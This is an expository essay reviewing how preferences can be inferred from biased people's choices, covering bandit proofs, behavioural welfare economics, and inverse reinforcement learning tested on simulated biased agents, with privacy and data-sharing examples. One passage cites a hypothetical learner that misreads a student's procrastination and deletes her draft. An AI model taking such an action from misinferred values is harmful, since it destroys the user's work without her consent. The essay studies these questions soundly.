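*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, October 2026) contains a proof about people who learn from experience but misperceive it. In its model, a user chooses repeatedly among several options. Option k turns out well with probability μₖ, which she doesn't know. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule after each result. She chooses by Thompson sampling, which means she draws a success rate for each option at random from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. An observer sees which options she takes but not how they turn out.

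Now suppose her perception has a fixed distortion. She recognises a good result as good with probability u, and mistakes a bad one for good with probability v. The rate at which she seems to succeed is then

νₖ = u·μₖ + v·(1 − μₖ)

Biechy and colleagues prove that the biased user acts exactly like an unbiased user in a world where the true success rates are νₖ. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they make their first choice with the same probabilities. Each then perceives a success with the same probability and updates in the same way, so the probabilities also match for every later choice. Therefore, no method that uses only their choices can identify the biased user better than a random guess.

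Suppose a user fails to notice half the harms from a free app, so that u = 1 and v = 0.5. The app leaks her data in 20% of months. Her perceived rate of good months is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, so she thinks it harms her in only 10% of months. If she missed half the harms of every app, she would still choose the safest one, because halving all the rates keeps them in the same order. But if the alternative is a private app that has an obvious outage in 15% of months, she will come to prefer the free app, which is worse if a leak and an outage are equally bad. An unbiased user whose free app leaked data in only 10% of months would behave identically. The proof covers this case because it uses only the perceived rate for each option, so it holds even when the distortion differs between options.

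An observer with independent records of the leaks could see that something was wrong. As in the shopping example, it would then have to determine whether the user fails to notice leaks or minds them less than outages. Biechy and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that every user wants as many good results as possible. Their proof therefore shows that choices can hide a bias even when the observer already knows what the user values.

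One suggestion is that data on many users in the same environment could reveal the true rates. But if environments can vary without restriction, a whole population of biased users can look unbiased too.

### Tests that expose a bias

Biechy and colleagues get a more hopeful result for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In their model, the user notices every good result, but the more confident she is in an option, the less likely she is to notice when it fails. Her chance of noticing a failure is at most C·(1 − confidence)ᵖ, with p greater than 1, so it shrinks quickly as she becomes sure.

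This bias can keep people on a worse option. In one simulation, 1,824 of 4,000 users got stuck on an option that worked half the time, although another worked 80% of the time. An observer can test for the bias by making the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will switch, while a biased user will mistake the failures for successes and stay. Biechy and colleagues prove that, after enough forced failures, the observer can tell from the user's next choice which kind she is, with as small a chance of error as the observer likes, provided the conditions hold for that error rate. The user must have this particular bias and already be confident in the option, and the observer's calculation depends on knowing her initial beliefs.

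In the simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to classify users with 95% accuracy, far fewer than the guaranteed limit of 260. In a gentler version of the test, the user chooses freely and the observer causes a failure only when the user picks the option being tested. This version took 27 rounds and caused an unbiased user fewer failures, about 10 on average. These figures are for an extreme bias. With the settings used, the formula implies that the biased user at first notices about one failure in 3,600. With a much weaker bias, the gentler test did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds.

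The test may not work at all for fixed distortions. If v = 0, the user never mistakes a bad result for a good one, so she sees every forced failure as a failure, just as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues prove that no schedule of forced failures can distinguish the two users in this case.

The user who misses half of all harms has v = 0.5, so forced failures affect her differently from an unbiased user. Suppose her beliefs about the free app are equivalent to having seen five good months and one bad one. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user would count 5 good months out of 22, while she would count about 13. The two users' behaviour should soon diverge, but Biechy and colleagues leave open how many rounds a reliable test would need.

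### If the failures were privacy harms

In a simulation, a forced failure is only a zero in a table, but for the user of the free app it would be a leak of her data, and the observer would have to cause about 16 of them. An unbiased user would notice and suffer every leak, and the observer would learn only that her perception was accurate. Leaks are also hard to undo, because she can't take back an address that strangers have already seen.

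The observer could fake the leaks instead, perhaps by sending her false breach notices. Biechy and colleagues would prohibit fabricated outcomes. They consider even 16 real failures far too disruptive for ordinary use, and want tests confined to low-stakes settings where users have consented and can verify the evidence. Such a study might use dummy accounts with small sums of money at risk. Its results might not apply to real data, since people may watch a dummy account less carefully than their own, or more carefully because they know they are in an experiment.

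The test is also hard to apply in practice because the user must see a result after every choice, and most privacy harms arrive late or never become visible. A user who keeps the app after a leak may not have heard about it. If she leaves, she may be annoyed or tired of the test, so Biechy and colleagues call for randomised controls to separate such reactions from a change of belief.

Telling the customer the actual rate of fraud seems a better intervention than harming her, since it takes a minute and leaves her better informed. The proof about forced failures doesn't cover this intervention, and she might disbelieve or ignore the figure. But if she reads it and asks to reverse her earlier choices, that is fairly good evidence that they were mistakes. Biechy and colleagues point out that finding a bias doesn't settle what to do about it, and an assistant that tells her what it found at least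 leaves the decision to her.

### Recovering beliefs and values together

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, the study of how people choose among a few options over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares that work with machine learning. Researchers in both fields try to recover a person's rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to, and discount factor, which measures how much the person cares about the future.

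Choices alone can't separate a person's values from their mistakes, because there are far more unknowns than measurable quantities. For example, with ten situations and two possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour contains ten numbers, the probability of choosing one action over the other in each situation. There are around 200 unknowns, most of them the person's beliefs about how likely each action is to lead from each situation to every other. Even the values of actions are only partly recoverable, because choices in the noisily rational model depend only on differences in value.

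To make progress, researchers have to add premises or data:

| What they add | What they can recover | The customer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption that beliefs are correct, and one action of known value in each situation | Her rewards | She knows that the chance of fraud is 5% | If she doesn't, her weight comes out as 0.2 |
| A known reward function, and a simple form for beliefs | Her beliefs | A dollar lost to fraud counts as a dollar, so she thinks the chance is 1% | She may also value privacy for its own sake |
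| Behaviour in two environments with different odds | Her rewards, up to a constant | Compare her choices before and after fraud becomes more common | She may not know the odds in either |
| Her own estimate of the odds | Her beliefs, and from them her rewards | She puts the chance of fraud at 1% | She may answer carelessly or have no estimate |

The learner in the shopping example assumed correct beliefs, an assumption economists call rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded outcomes, without an explicit model of what leads to what, implicitly make the same assumption. The action of known value is usually something like leaving, whose value researchers set to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this value is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly while its rewards and predictions are wrong.

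A study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, which Rawat and Rust describe, worked in the opposite direction. It assumed that servers get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and used their choices of where to serve to infer what they believed about their chances of winning. The servers did not play optimally, which the study attributes to distorted beliefs. The approach suits tennis because players clearly want to win. It would suit the customer if she cared only about money. But if disclosure itself bothered her as much as losing a dollar, only $1 of her $2 break-even price would reflect the risk of fraud. She would then believe the chance of fraud was 0.5%, half of what the learner had calculated.

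Evidence from two environments is attractive because companies often run experiments. Cao and colleagues proved that it identifies rewards up to a constant if the odds differ enough between the environments. But the learner still has to know what the person believes in each one. If a customer always thinks fraud is a fifth as likely as it really is, the learner will estimate her weight as 0.2 in every environment, and that agreement will make the wrong answer look well supported.

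The remaining option is to ask people for their own estimates of the odds, as Manski proposed. This seems the most promising addition for privacy choices because it asks directly about the missing quantity, which is what people believe. It assumes that people report their beliefs honestly and with some care. We can't prove this from their behaviour, but it is a much weaker assumption than that everyone knows the odds.

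### How much the proofs matter in practice

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a learner that assumes nothing about how people plan, and nobody builds such a learner. Real systems make strong assumptions, usually that people are noisily rational, so they won't conclude that the customer hates everything she does. Even mild assumptions, such as that people do better than chance on easy choices, eliminate the absurd explanations. But mild assumptions don't distinguish a customer who cares little about privacy from one who doesn't know the risks, which is the distinction an assistant handling her data most needs.

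Learning from choices has worked fairly well in other areas. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million trips to learn which routes people prefer, and that the quality of its recommendations improved by 16 to 24%. They also cite field experiments in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. Drivers see how long a route took and can try another the next day, so their beliefs are probably close to correct, and the standard assumption does little harm. Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks like this one.

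Privacy choices rarely give people such feedback. Rawat and Rust also find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are only partly rational. Some learners assume a particular bias or try to estimate one from behaviour, but the proofs imply that these learners also need an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

Still, an assistant doesn't always need to know a person's exact values. Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions hold under every explanation that fits the data, and the same is true of some decisions. Suppose the customer's assistant knows that the expected harm from an offer is $10, but only that her weight is between 0.2 and 1. It can refuse anything below $2 and accept anything above $10, because those answers are right for any weight in that range. Between those prices, the right answer depends on whether she cares little about the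 harm or doesn't know much about it, so the assistant should tell her the odds and let her choose.

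## How economists decide which choices are mistakes

If we tell the customer the odds and let her choose again, we are assuming that her informed choice should count for more than her earlier ones. Economists have to make similar assumptions whenever they judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Behavioural welfare economics, the branch that studies this problem, has several rival ways of deciding which choices to trust.

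### Keeping choice as the standard

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, stay as close as they can to Samuelson's approach. They think choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, so a theory of welfare doesn't need to identify the hidden goals behind them.

Some economists separate the options in a decision from its "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may sway a person but that someone choosing on her behalf should ignore, such as the default, the order of the options or the time of day. To tell the two apart, they suggest imagining that somebody else makes the decision. For example, a car's colour is part of the option because it stays the same whoever chooses the car, whereas a pre-ticked consent box is an ancillary condition because the tick no longer matters once an assistant answers for the person.

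Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Suppose the customer refuses $1 for her data whether the box starts out ticked or empty, but accepts $3 only when it starts out ticked. Then refusing $1 is better for her than accepting it, but the rule doesn't rank accepting $3 against refusing it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, and that no other rule that respects every choice in this way can rank more pairs of options.

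The rule is hard to apply to a log of clicks because it relies on options that a person never chooses, and a noisily rational person chooses every option some of the time. An analyst could conclude nothing from the rule without first dismissing the rare choices as slips.

To settle more comparisons, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices they call suspect, in which the person misunderstood her options. Suppose someone picks x when she hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we trust the choice of x. An eye test, a brain scan or a short quiz could also show that she had missed something important. On this account, a mistake is a choice made in suspect conditions that contradicts the person's choices in better conditions. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the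 road after looking only to the left, not because they want to be run over but because they looked the wrong way, although they know that traffic comes from the right.

Asking the customer one question about fraud would show that she has the odds wrong. Her uninformed acceptances would then be excluded, along with the weight of 0.2 that the learner inferred from them. But if all her choices about location data were uninformed, none would be left to learn from. Bernheim and Rangel anticipate this problem for young children and people with dementia, and suggest relying on the choices of similar people who understand. For data terms, those would be the few users who know what the terms mean, and some of them probably found out because they already cared about privacy more than most.

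Discarding suspect choices doesn't resolve conflicts between plans and actions. Suppose a user decides on Monday to turn on two-step login at the weekend, but when the weekend comes she decides not to. She understood her options both times, so neither choice is suspect. Asking her on Monday which decision should count doesn't help, because her answer is another choice made days before she has to do the chore. Bernheim and Rangel leave such conflicts unresolved.

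### Warning signs

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, give more practical guidance on when to be suspicious. They contrast revealed preferences with what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests, and list five circumstances in which the two are likely to differ. Their evidence comes mainly from retirement saving, but each circumstance has a close counterpart in data terms:

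| Warning sign | Evidence from saving and investment | Counterpart in data terms |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | At four companies, 25–43% of new employees were in the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up, and 86–96% if they had to opt out | A consent box that starts out ticked |
| Complexity | For every ten extra funds on the menu, 1.5 to 2 percentage points fewer employees join the plan | Long terms and a list of data "partners" |
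| Little personal experience | After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, workers at other firms barely reduced their holdings of their own employer's stock | Harm that arrives years later, or that the user never traces to its cause |
| Marketing by others | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ about tenfold | A consent screen designed by the company that wants the data |
| Costs and benefits at different times | People plan to invest and then put it off | A discount today and a risk later |

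Three of the four employers added large contributions of their own, so employees there who stayed out of the retirement plan were giving up money. A learner would infer that most employees didn't want to save for retirement if it had data only from the sign-up system, and that nearly all did if it had data only from the opt-out system.

Beshears and colleagues use a calculation to show how timing creates a conflict between what an investor plans and what she does. An investment reduces her well-being by 4 units when she makes it and increases it by 6 units one period later. Her present bias halves the weight she gives to anything in the future. When she plans ahead, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so she values the investment at −2 + 3 = 1 and plans to make it. When the time comes, she counts the loss in full, values the investment at −4 + 3 = −1, and backs out.

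The customer's two-dollar deal can show all five warning signs, which is a good reason not to take her acceptance at face value. But we can't tell from the signs how large her mistake is, or even its direction. A user who rejects every request without reading it has also made a complicated choice with little experience of the consequences, and she may be turning down offers that would suit her.

Beshears and colleagues discuss six methods for estimating people's interests despite these problems, and consider none of them ideal. One is to fit a model of behaviour that includes the biases, then add premises about which parts of the model reflect the person's interests. For example, an economist might respect people's attitudes to risk but not their impatience, reasoning that only the chance of dying justifies caring less about the future. These premises serve the same purpose as the normative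 assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning.

### Learning from a mistaken choice

Bernheim and Rangel discard mistaken choices, but Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, would keep them, because they still contain information about what a person wants if we can work out what she believed.

They illustrate this with a woman who bets on a fair coin. Before any flips, she prefers a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails to one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. This is sensible because the first bet pays $105 on average and the second pays $102.50. After three heads in a row, however, she picks the second bet. If we assume only that she values money equally however the coin lands, she must now think tails is more likely than heads. If she also wants the highest expected winnings, she must put the chance of tails above about 54%. Likewise,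 after three tails, she bets on heads. She is committing the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next flip, and vice versa.

Next, she bets for fruit. Before any flips, she prefers bets that pay five pieces to bets that pay four. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. After three tails, she again takes the smaller prizes, but with the oranges on heads. An economist who assumed that she reasons correctly would have to conclude that she likes less fruit after a run of identical flips. A better explanation is that, because of the fallacy, she puts the oranges on the side she thinks is due, so she must like oranges more than apples. Her choices reveal this preference even though they don't improve her chance of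 getting oranges, which is one half either way.

Once we know her mistake, we can also see how to help her. Suppose that, after three heads, she could switch to a new coin, with the lower payoff in each bet reduced by a dollar. The bets would then pay $120 and $89, or $84 and $120. With the new coin she would pick the better bet and win $104.50 on average, compared with $102.50 if she stayed. But she may well stay, because the old coin pays slightly more and she thinks she can predict it.

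Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) turns this into a general procedure. An economist finds a choice where a person's preferences are obvious, so that the choice works as a bet and reveals her beliefs. The economist then compares those beliefs with the facts and looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains her other behaviour. For example, the shopping customer could choose between $20 if a randomly selected user of the app suffers fraud and a lottery ticket with a 3% chance of $20. If she takes the ticket, she thinks the chance of fraud is below 3%, when it is actually 5%. The bet should be about a stranger because, as Kőszegi and Rabin warn, the method can fail when people already have a stake in the outcome. A bet on her own misfortune would also insure her against it, so she might take it even if she thought the risk was very small.

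A similar bet can reveal people's mistakes about their own future behaviour. If someone chooses to receive a small payment only when she exercises instead of watching television, and then always watches television, she has probably overestimated her self-control. The same test would work for the user who plans to turn on two-step login at the weekend.

Bernheim and Rangel doubt that economists, neuroscientists or psychologists can usually reconstruct what a person thought she was choosing. Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, it may be unclear which one. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic and then asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide if she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, but her earlier choice is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still valued. An assistant would need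 to know which kind of mistake a user had made before deciding whether to hold her to her plans about two-step login.

*Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) adds a more general difficulty that arises even for people who never make mistakes. A person's choices from a menu don't show whether she is glad to have the menu. Someone who always shares money when she has the chance may enjoy giving, or she may share only to avoid guilt and prefer not to have the option. A user who lets an app copy her contacts because a friend is waiting for her to join might likewise wish the app had never requested them. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that, whatever a person chooses in each situation, any of those situations could be the one that makes her happiest.

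Some economists conclude that colleagues who trust every choice also rely on assumptions that choices can't test. Surveys of happiness can sometimes fill the gap. For example, Gruber and Mullainathan found that people likely to smoke were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. A government could use that finding without settling whether smoking is a mistake.

### The informed-chooser method

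A more direct way to find out what people would choose if they understood the costs is to explain the costs and have them choose again. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with compact fluorescent light bulbs (CFLs), which were then the main alternative to incandescent bulbs. A CFL saved about $5 a year, yet in 2010 American homes had them in only 28% of the sockets that could take one. Many people disliked CFLs, but others may not have realised how much money the bulbs could save them.

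Allcott and Taubinsky recruited participants through a nationally representative online platform. They measured how much more each person would pay for a CFL by having participants choose between the two kinds of bulb at a series of relative prices, with real purchases at stake. They then gave a randomly selected group information about energy costs, and everyone chose again. Using each person's earlier choices, they could measure the information's effect separately for people who were initially keen on CFLs and those who were against them.

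The information raised the CFL's market share by about 12 percentage points at normal prices. At the start, people would pay an average of $2.90 extra for a CFL, and the information raised that amount by $2.30. If the information only helped people understand the costs, $2.30 measures their average mistake. The best subsidy was slightly higher, at about $3, because it depends on the mistakes of the people whose purchases it would change.

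Many people still wanted incandescent bulbs after learning the costs, and would pay substantially more to get them. Allcott and Taubinsky calculated that a ban on incandescents would harm these people more than it would help the uninformed, and this result held under most of the alternative assumptions they tried. A compact fluorescent bulb saved about $40 over its lifetime, so a regulator who considered only savings would have attributed nearly every incandescent purchase to ignorance.

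Allcott and Taubinsky assume that information changes only what people understand. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach, but treat it as a useful approximation. Participants might also change their choices to please the researchers, for example. A second experiment, in a home-improvement store, found no statistically significant effect of information on market share, and the largest plausible effect was around 5 percentage points. Shoppers may have been distracted, or the store may already have told them enough. Either way, the share of people who changed their minds depended a good deal on the setting.

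For the shopping customer, the method would compare her break-even price before and after she hears that the chance of fraud is 5%. If the price rises from $2 to $10, her mistake was worth $8. If it stays at $2, she cares little about the risk, as the assistant originally inferred.

The experimenter needs a true figure to give the participant, though. Anyone can calculate what a bulb costs to run from its wattage and the price of electricity, but how often a sale of location data leads to fraud can't be calculated as reliably. The presentation also matters, because a bare percentage and a story about a pensioner ruined by fraud might both count as information but would probably produce different "informed" choices.

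### When the outcome differs from what people expected

Once we know what someone believed, we can calculate what her mistake costs her. The formula from Train starts with the value of the available options as the person sees them. It then adds, for each option, her chance of choosing it multiplied by the gap between its real value and the value she expected:

welfare = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · expected value) + Σ P(choose) · (real value − expected value)

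The first term is the standard formula for the value of a set of options under the noisily rational model. For the $3 offer with β = 1, the customer thinks that accepting is worth $1 and declining is worth nothing, so the first term is ln(e¹ + e⁰), or $1.31. Accepting is really worth −$7, which is $8 less than she expects, and she accepts 73% of the time, so the second term is −$5.85. The total is −$4.54, which means the offer made her $4.54 worse off, although an economist who trusted her choices would report that it made her $1.31 better off.

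Even this calculation includes a judgement about mistakes. The first term treats the random part of her behaviour as the result of good reasons the economist can't see, perhaps that she needed the money more on some days. If we treat it as slips of the thumb instead, her loss is 73% of $7, or $5.12. The two figures differ by more than 10%, and her choices alone don't show which is right. Economists have since applied Train's correction to cookie banners.

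### Whether there is an error-free chooser to recover

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to trying to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, which they call preference purification. They argue that economists who do this picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's real preferences. They also argue that these economists assume the inner agent is rational without giving a psychological account of how it thinks.

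Suppose a user knows exactly what tracking involves, but accepts it when the consent box starts out ticked and refuses when it starts out empty. She has no false belief to correct, and she may not have a settled preference. Removing the default wouldn't reveal one, because a screen with two blank buttons is just another way of asking. The shopping customer, by contrast, is wrong about a number. We can tell her the right one and watch what she does, without assuming that some part of her reasons perfectly. So the objection seems much more damaging to attempts to correct for framing than to attempts to correct for ignorance.

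*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes are consistent with each other. If purified preferences only have to meet the structural standard, no inner reasoner has to exist. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't help much with the consent box, since always accepting and always refusing are equally consistent.

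Sugden would give up the search for purified preferences. According to Collins's review, Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* tries to replace the utilitarian basis of economics, which adds up people's welfare, with a contractarian one, which looks to what people could agree to. Kőszegi and Rabin reject a similar view because preferences hidden by mistakes would never influence such an agreement. For example, if most users underestimate the risk of fraud, they may agree to rules that let companies buy their location data for two dollars.

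Paternalism is a separate objection. Someone could believe that people have true preferences and still not want an economist, or an AI assistant, to decide what those preferences are. Thoma (2020) describes an anti-paternalist ideal in traditional welfare economics, which is attractive for its humility about what is good for other people. Economists seem to abandon that humility when they discard some of people's choices as mistakes.

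Kőszegi and Rabin reply that they take a person's values from her own behaviour, as they did with the woman who liked oranges. They also think it is paternalistic to withhold the analysis for fear that governments will use it to interfere. Bernheim and Rangel want economists to state which choices they exclude, so that critics can add them back and see whether the conclusion changes. The light-bulb study is also somewhat reassuring, because taking mistakes seriously led to an argument against a ban.

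Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a policy may help people who make one kind of mistake and not affect rational people, yet hurt people who make a different mistake. For example, a frightening warning about fraud might help users who underestimate the risk and have no effect on those who judge it correctly. But it would push users who overestimate the risk to refuse even more offers that would benefit them.

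### Costs to other people

A choice can be fully informed and right for the chooser but still harm someone else. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies markets in which one user's data reveals information about others. Once other people's data has exposed a user, she has less reason to protect her own, so she will sell it for less.

Suppose two housemates, Ana and Ben, would each lose $10 if a company learned their address. Ana sells her location history for $11 and comes out $1 ahead, but the sale costs Ben $10. He now has nothing to protect, so he sells his own history for $1. The company has paid the pair $12 for information that costs them $20 to reveal. If each had expected the other to sell, both might have accepted $1, and the company would have paid only $2.

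Neither Ana nor Ben misjudged anything. Ben's choice would pass every test in the informed-chooser method, because he already knows all the facts. But a learner that observed him accept $1 would infer that he values the secrecy of his address at no more than $1, even though he would have wanted at least $10 before Ana sold. To infer his values correctly, the learner would need data on what the company had already found out about him from other people.

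Acemoglu and colleagues show that this effect leads to too much sharing, and that under some conditions people would be better off with no data market. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. The researchers propose a form of mediated data sharing that would help. A personal assistant can't do much by itself, however well it understands its user. Ben's assistant would be right to take the dollar, since refusing it wouldn't make his address secret again. To keep it secret, he would have needed an agreement with Ana before she sold.

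## Tests of learning methods on biased choosers

Economists can correct a misjudged choice by explaining the facts and asking again, but a program that has only a record of choices needs a model of the mistakes behind them. Researchers have tested several such models since the mid-2010s, nearly always on simulated people. The researchers set a simulated person's values themselves, so anyone can check whether the program recovered them. Most of the tests use gridworlds, small maps of squares that the simulated person crosses one step at a time, collecting rewards and avoiding hazards.

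### A learner that expects temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, designed a learner that accounts for false beliefs and present bias in people's choices. They model present bias as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias. If k = 1 and each step is one day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is discounted to $55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are $3.44 and $3.23. She therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the $100 becomes available.

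In the main scenario, Alice looks for lunch in a gridworld with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest path to the café, which passes one of the branches, and ends up eating doughnuts there. This makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, because the other branch was closer. Beth has similar preferences but reaches the café by a longer route that avoids temptation. Alice is "naive", meaning she expects her priorities to stay the same, while Beth is "sophisticated", meaning she predicts that hers will change.

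Some invented numbers show how Alice's plan can fail. Suppose a doughnut gives her 10 units of pleasure and takes away 8 one step later, while the café gives her 2 units and then another 6. Without discounting, the café is worth 8 and the doughnut 2. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is six. With k = 1, the doughnut is worth 10/5 − 8/6 = 0.7 to her and the café 2/7 + 6/8 = 1.0, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.2, so she chooses the doughnut.

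The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer which of many combinations of values, beliefs, discounting and random noise are likely given the path. For Alice, the likely explanations are that she behaves very randomly or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth's detour is harder to interpret if it also leads past a noodle shop that has closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, and the learner assigns some probability to both.

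Evans and colleagues then showed the learner three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The learner gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 human judges who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Their answers are better evidence against inferring preferences by counting purchases than for this model.

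The judges also needed background information to recognise temptation. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the person had accurate information and had been to the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation. In another, 71 people had no such background and more often mentioned a false belief or a plain preference. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement, since agreement with the judges shows only that people find the inference natural.

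### Learning the bias from behaviour

That learner can find only the biases its programmer thought of, and the wrong list of biases can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she misjudged how long the work would take. A learner that accounts only for present bias might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

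Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner, biases included, by training a neural network on behaviour. They simulated twelve kinds of people: one who plans perfectly, five with biases, and a version of each who also makes random slips. The biases were naive and sophisticated present bias, short-sightedness, and too much or too little confidence that a move would succeed. Each learner saw 8,000 examples of behaviour in gridworlds of 14 by 14 squares. The researchers then calculated how much real reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the learned values, as a share of the maximum:

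| What the learner assumes about the person's planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only that it works the same way in every gridworld | 2.6% |
| It is perfect | 67.0% |
| It is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| It is close to perfect, with adjustments to fit behaviour | 86.4% |
| It is whatever fits 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |

Given the impossibility theorems, we would expect a score like 2.6% from a learner that makes almost no assumptions. Yet that learner was the best of the five at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% and 64% for the two learners at the bottom of the table. As with the shopping customer, accurate predictions did not show that the learner had found the right values.

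Learning the bias therefore helped, but the neural network could only approximate planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner and tested it on the person who plans perfectly, the score rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that the benefit of learning biases was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning.

Their full results support a narrower conclusion. The exact planner beat the learned ones for all six people who made no random slips, including the biased ones. With random slips, its score fell to 9% for the noisily rational person and 48% for the two with present bias. Over all twelve people it averaged 72%, well below the learned planners. The network that assumed perfect planning failed with the same people, so both probably failed because they didn't allow for slips. Testing an exact planner that does allow for them would settle the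 matter, but the study doesn't include one.

The test is also fairly easy to do well on, because the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, as Shah explained in a 2020 interview with Filan, the host of a podcast on AI safety. A biased person who eventually reaches that square shows the learner where it is. The shopping customer's choices don't lead to a final destination like this. Shah was surprised that knowing the rewards in some tasks had helped so little, and by the time of the interview he doubted that the method would matter for aligning advanced AI. He expected a good assistant to learn mainly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with the user.

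### When a wrong model is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) later studied how much damage a wrong model does. In *Human irrationality*, they simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. They scored the learner by log loss, which is −ln of the probability it ends up giving to the person's true values. A learner that begins with four equally likely possibilities starts at a log loss of 1.39. Good evidence lowers this number, and confidence in a wrong answer raises it.

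When the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, its log loss could end up higher than if it had ignored their behaviour. In the shopping example, one choice is enough to cause this. Suppose the customer's assistant starts by giving equal probability to a weight of 0.2 and the true weight of 1, and assumes that she knows the odds of fraud. She then accepts a $3 offer. The assistant calculates that she had a 73% chance of accepting if the weight is 0.2, but less than a one in a thousand chance if it is 1. The probability it gives the true weight falls from 50% to about 0.1%, and its log loss rises from 0.7 to 6.7.

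If the learner has the right model of the bias, though, a biased person can reveal more about their values than a rational one. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible sets of values, which differed in how much weight they gave to speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their values. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. The learner's log loss was 1.38 for the far-sighted drivers, no better than guessing among the four sets, and 0.69 for the short-sighted ones, equivalent to giving the true set a probability of 50%.

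Privacy choices can also reveal more about a customer's values when she misjudges the risk. Suppose an app offers only $3, and we want to know whether a customer's weight on fraud is 1 or 2. If she knows the true odds, she will refuse almost every time whichever weight she has, so we learn almost nothing. If she thinks the expected harm is $2, she will accept 73% of the time with a weight of 1 and 27% of the time with a weight of 2. A dozen or so of her choices would usually be enough to tell which weight she has, provided we know what she believes.

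Nobody has a perfect model of human bias, but a rough one was enough in many of the simulations. A learner that assumed the right bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Assuming a slightly wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped.

### How far a small error can spread

Besides its reassuring result about proportional errors, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* proves a more alarming one. For any model of people and any record of actions that vary continuously, such as how hard someone presses a pedal, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose values are very far from those the learner infers. This hypothetical person deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the record. Real people are unlikely to do this, since they don't know which of their actions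 a learner will see.

The reassuring result rules out such people by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to values. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making the chocolate better should never switch her to vanilla. Most ordinary biases seem to meet this condition, although the researchers found a simple navigation problem that doesn't. Under the condition,

average squared error in the learned values ≤ (2/c) · D

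where c measures how sharply behaviour responds to values, and D is the gap between the person's behaviour and what the model predicts for someone with her true values.

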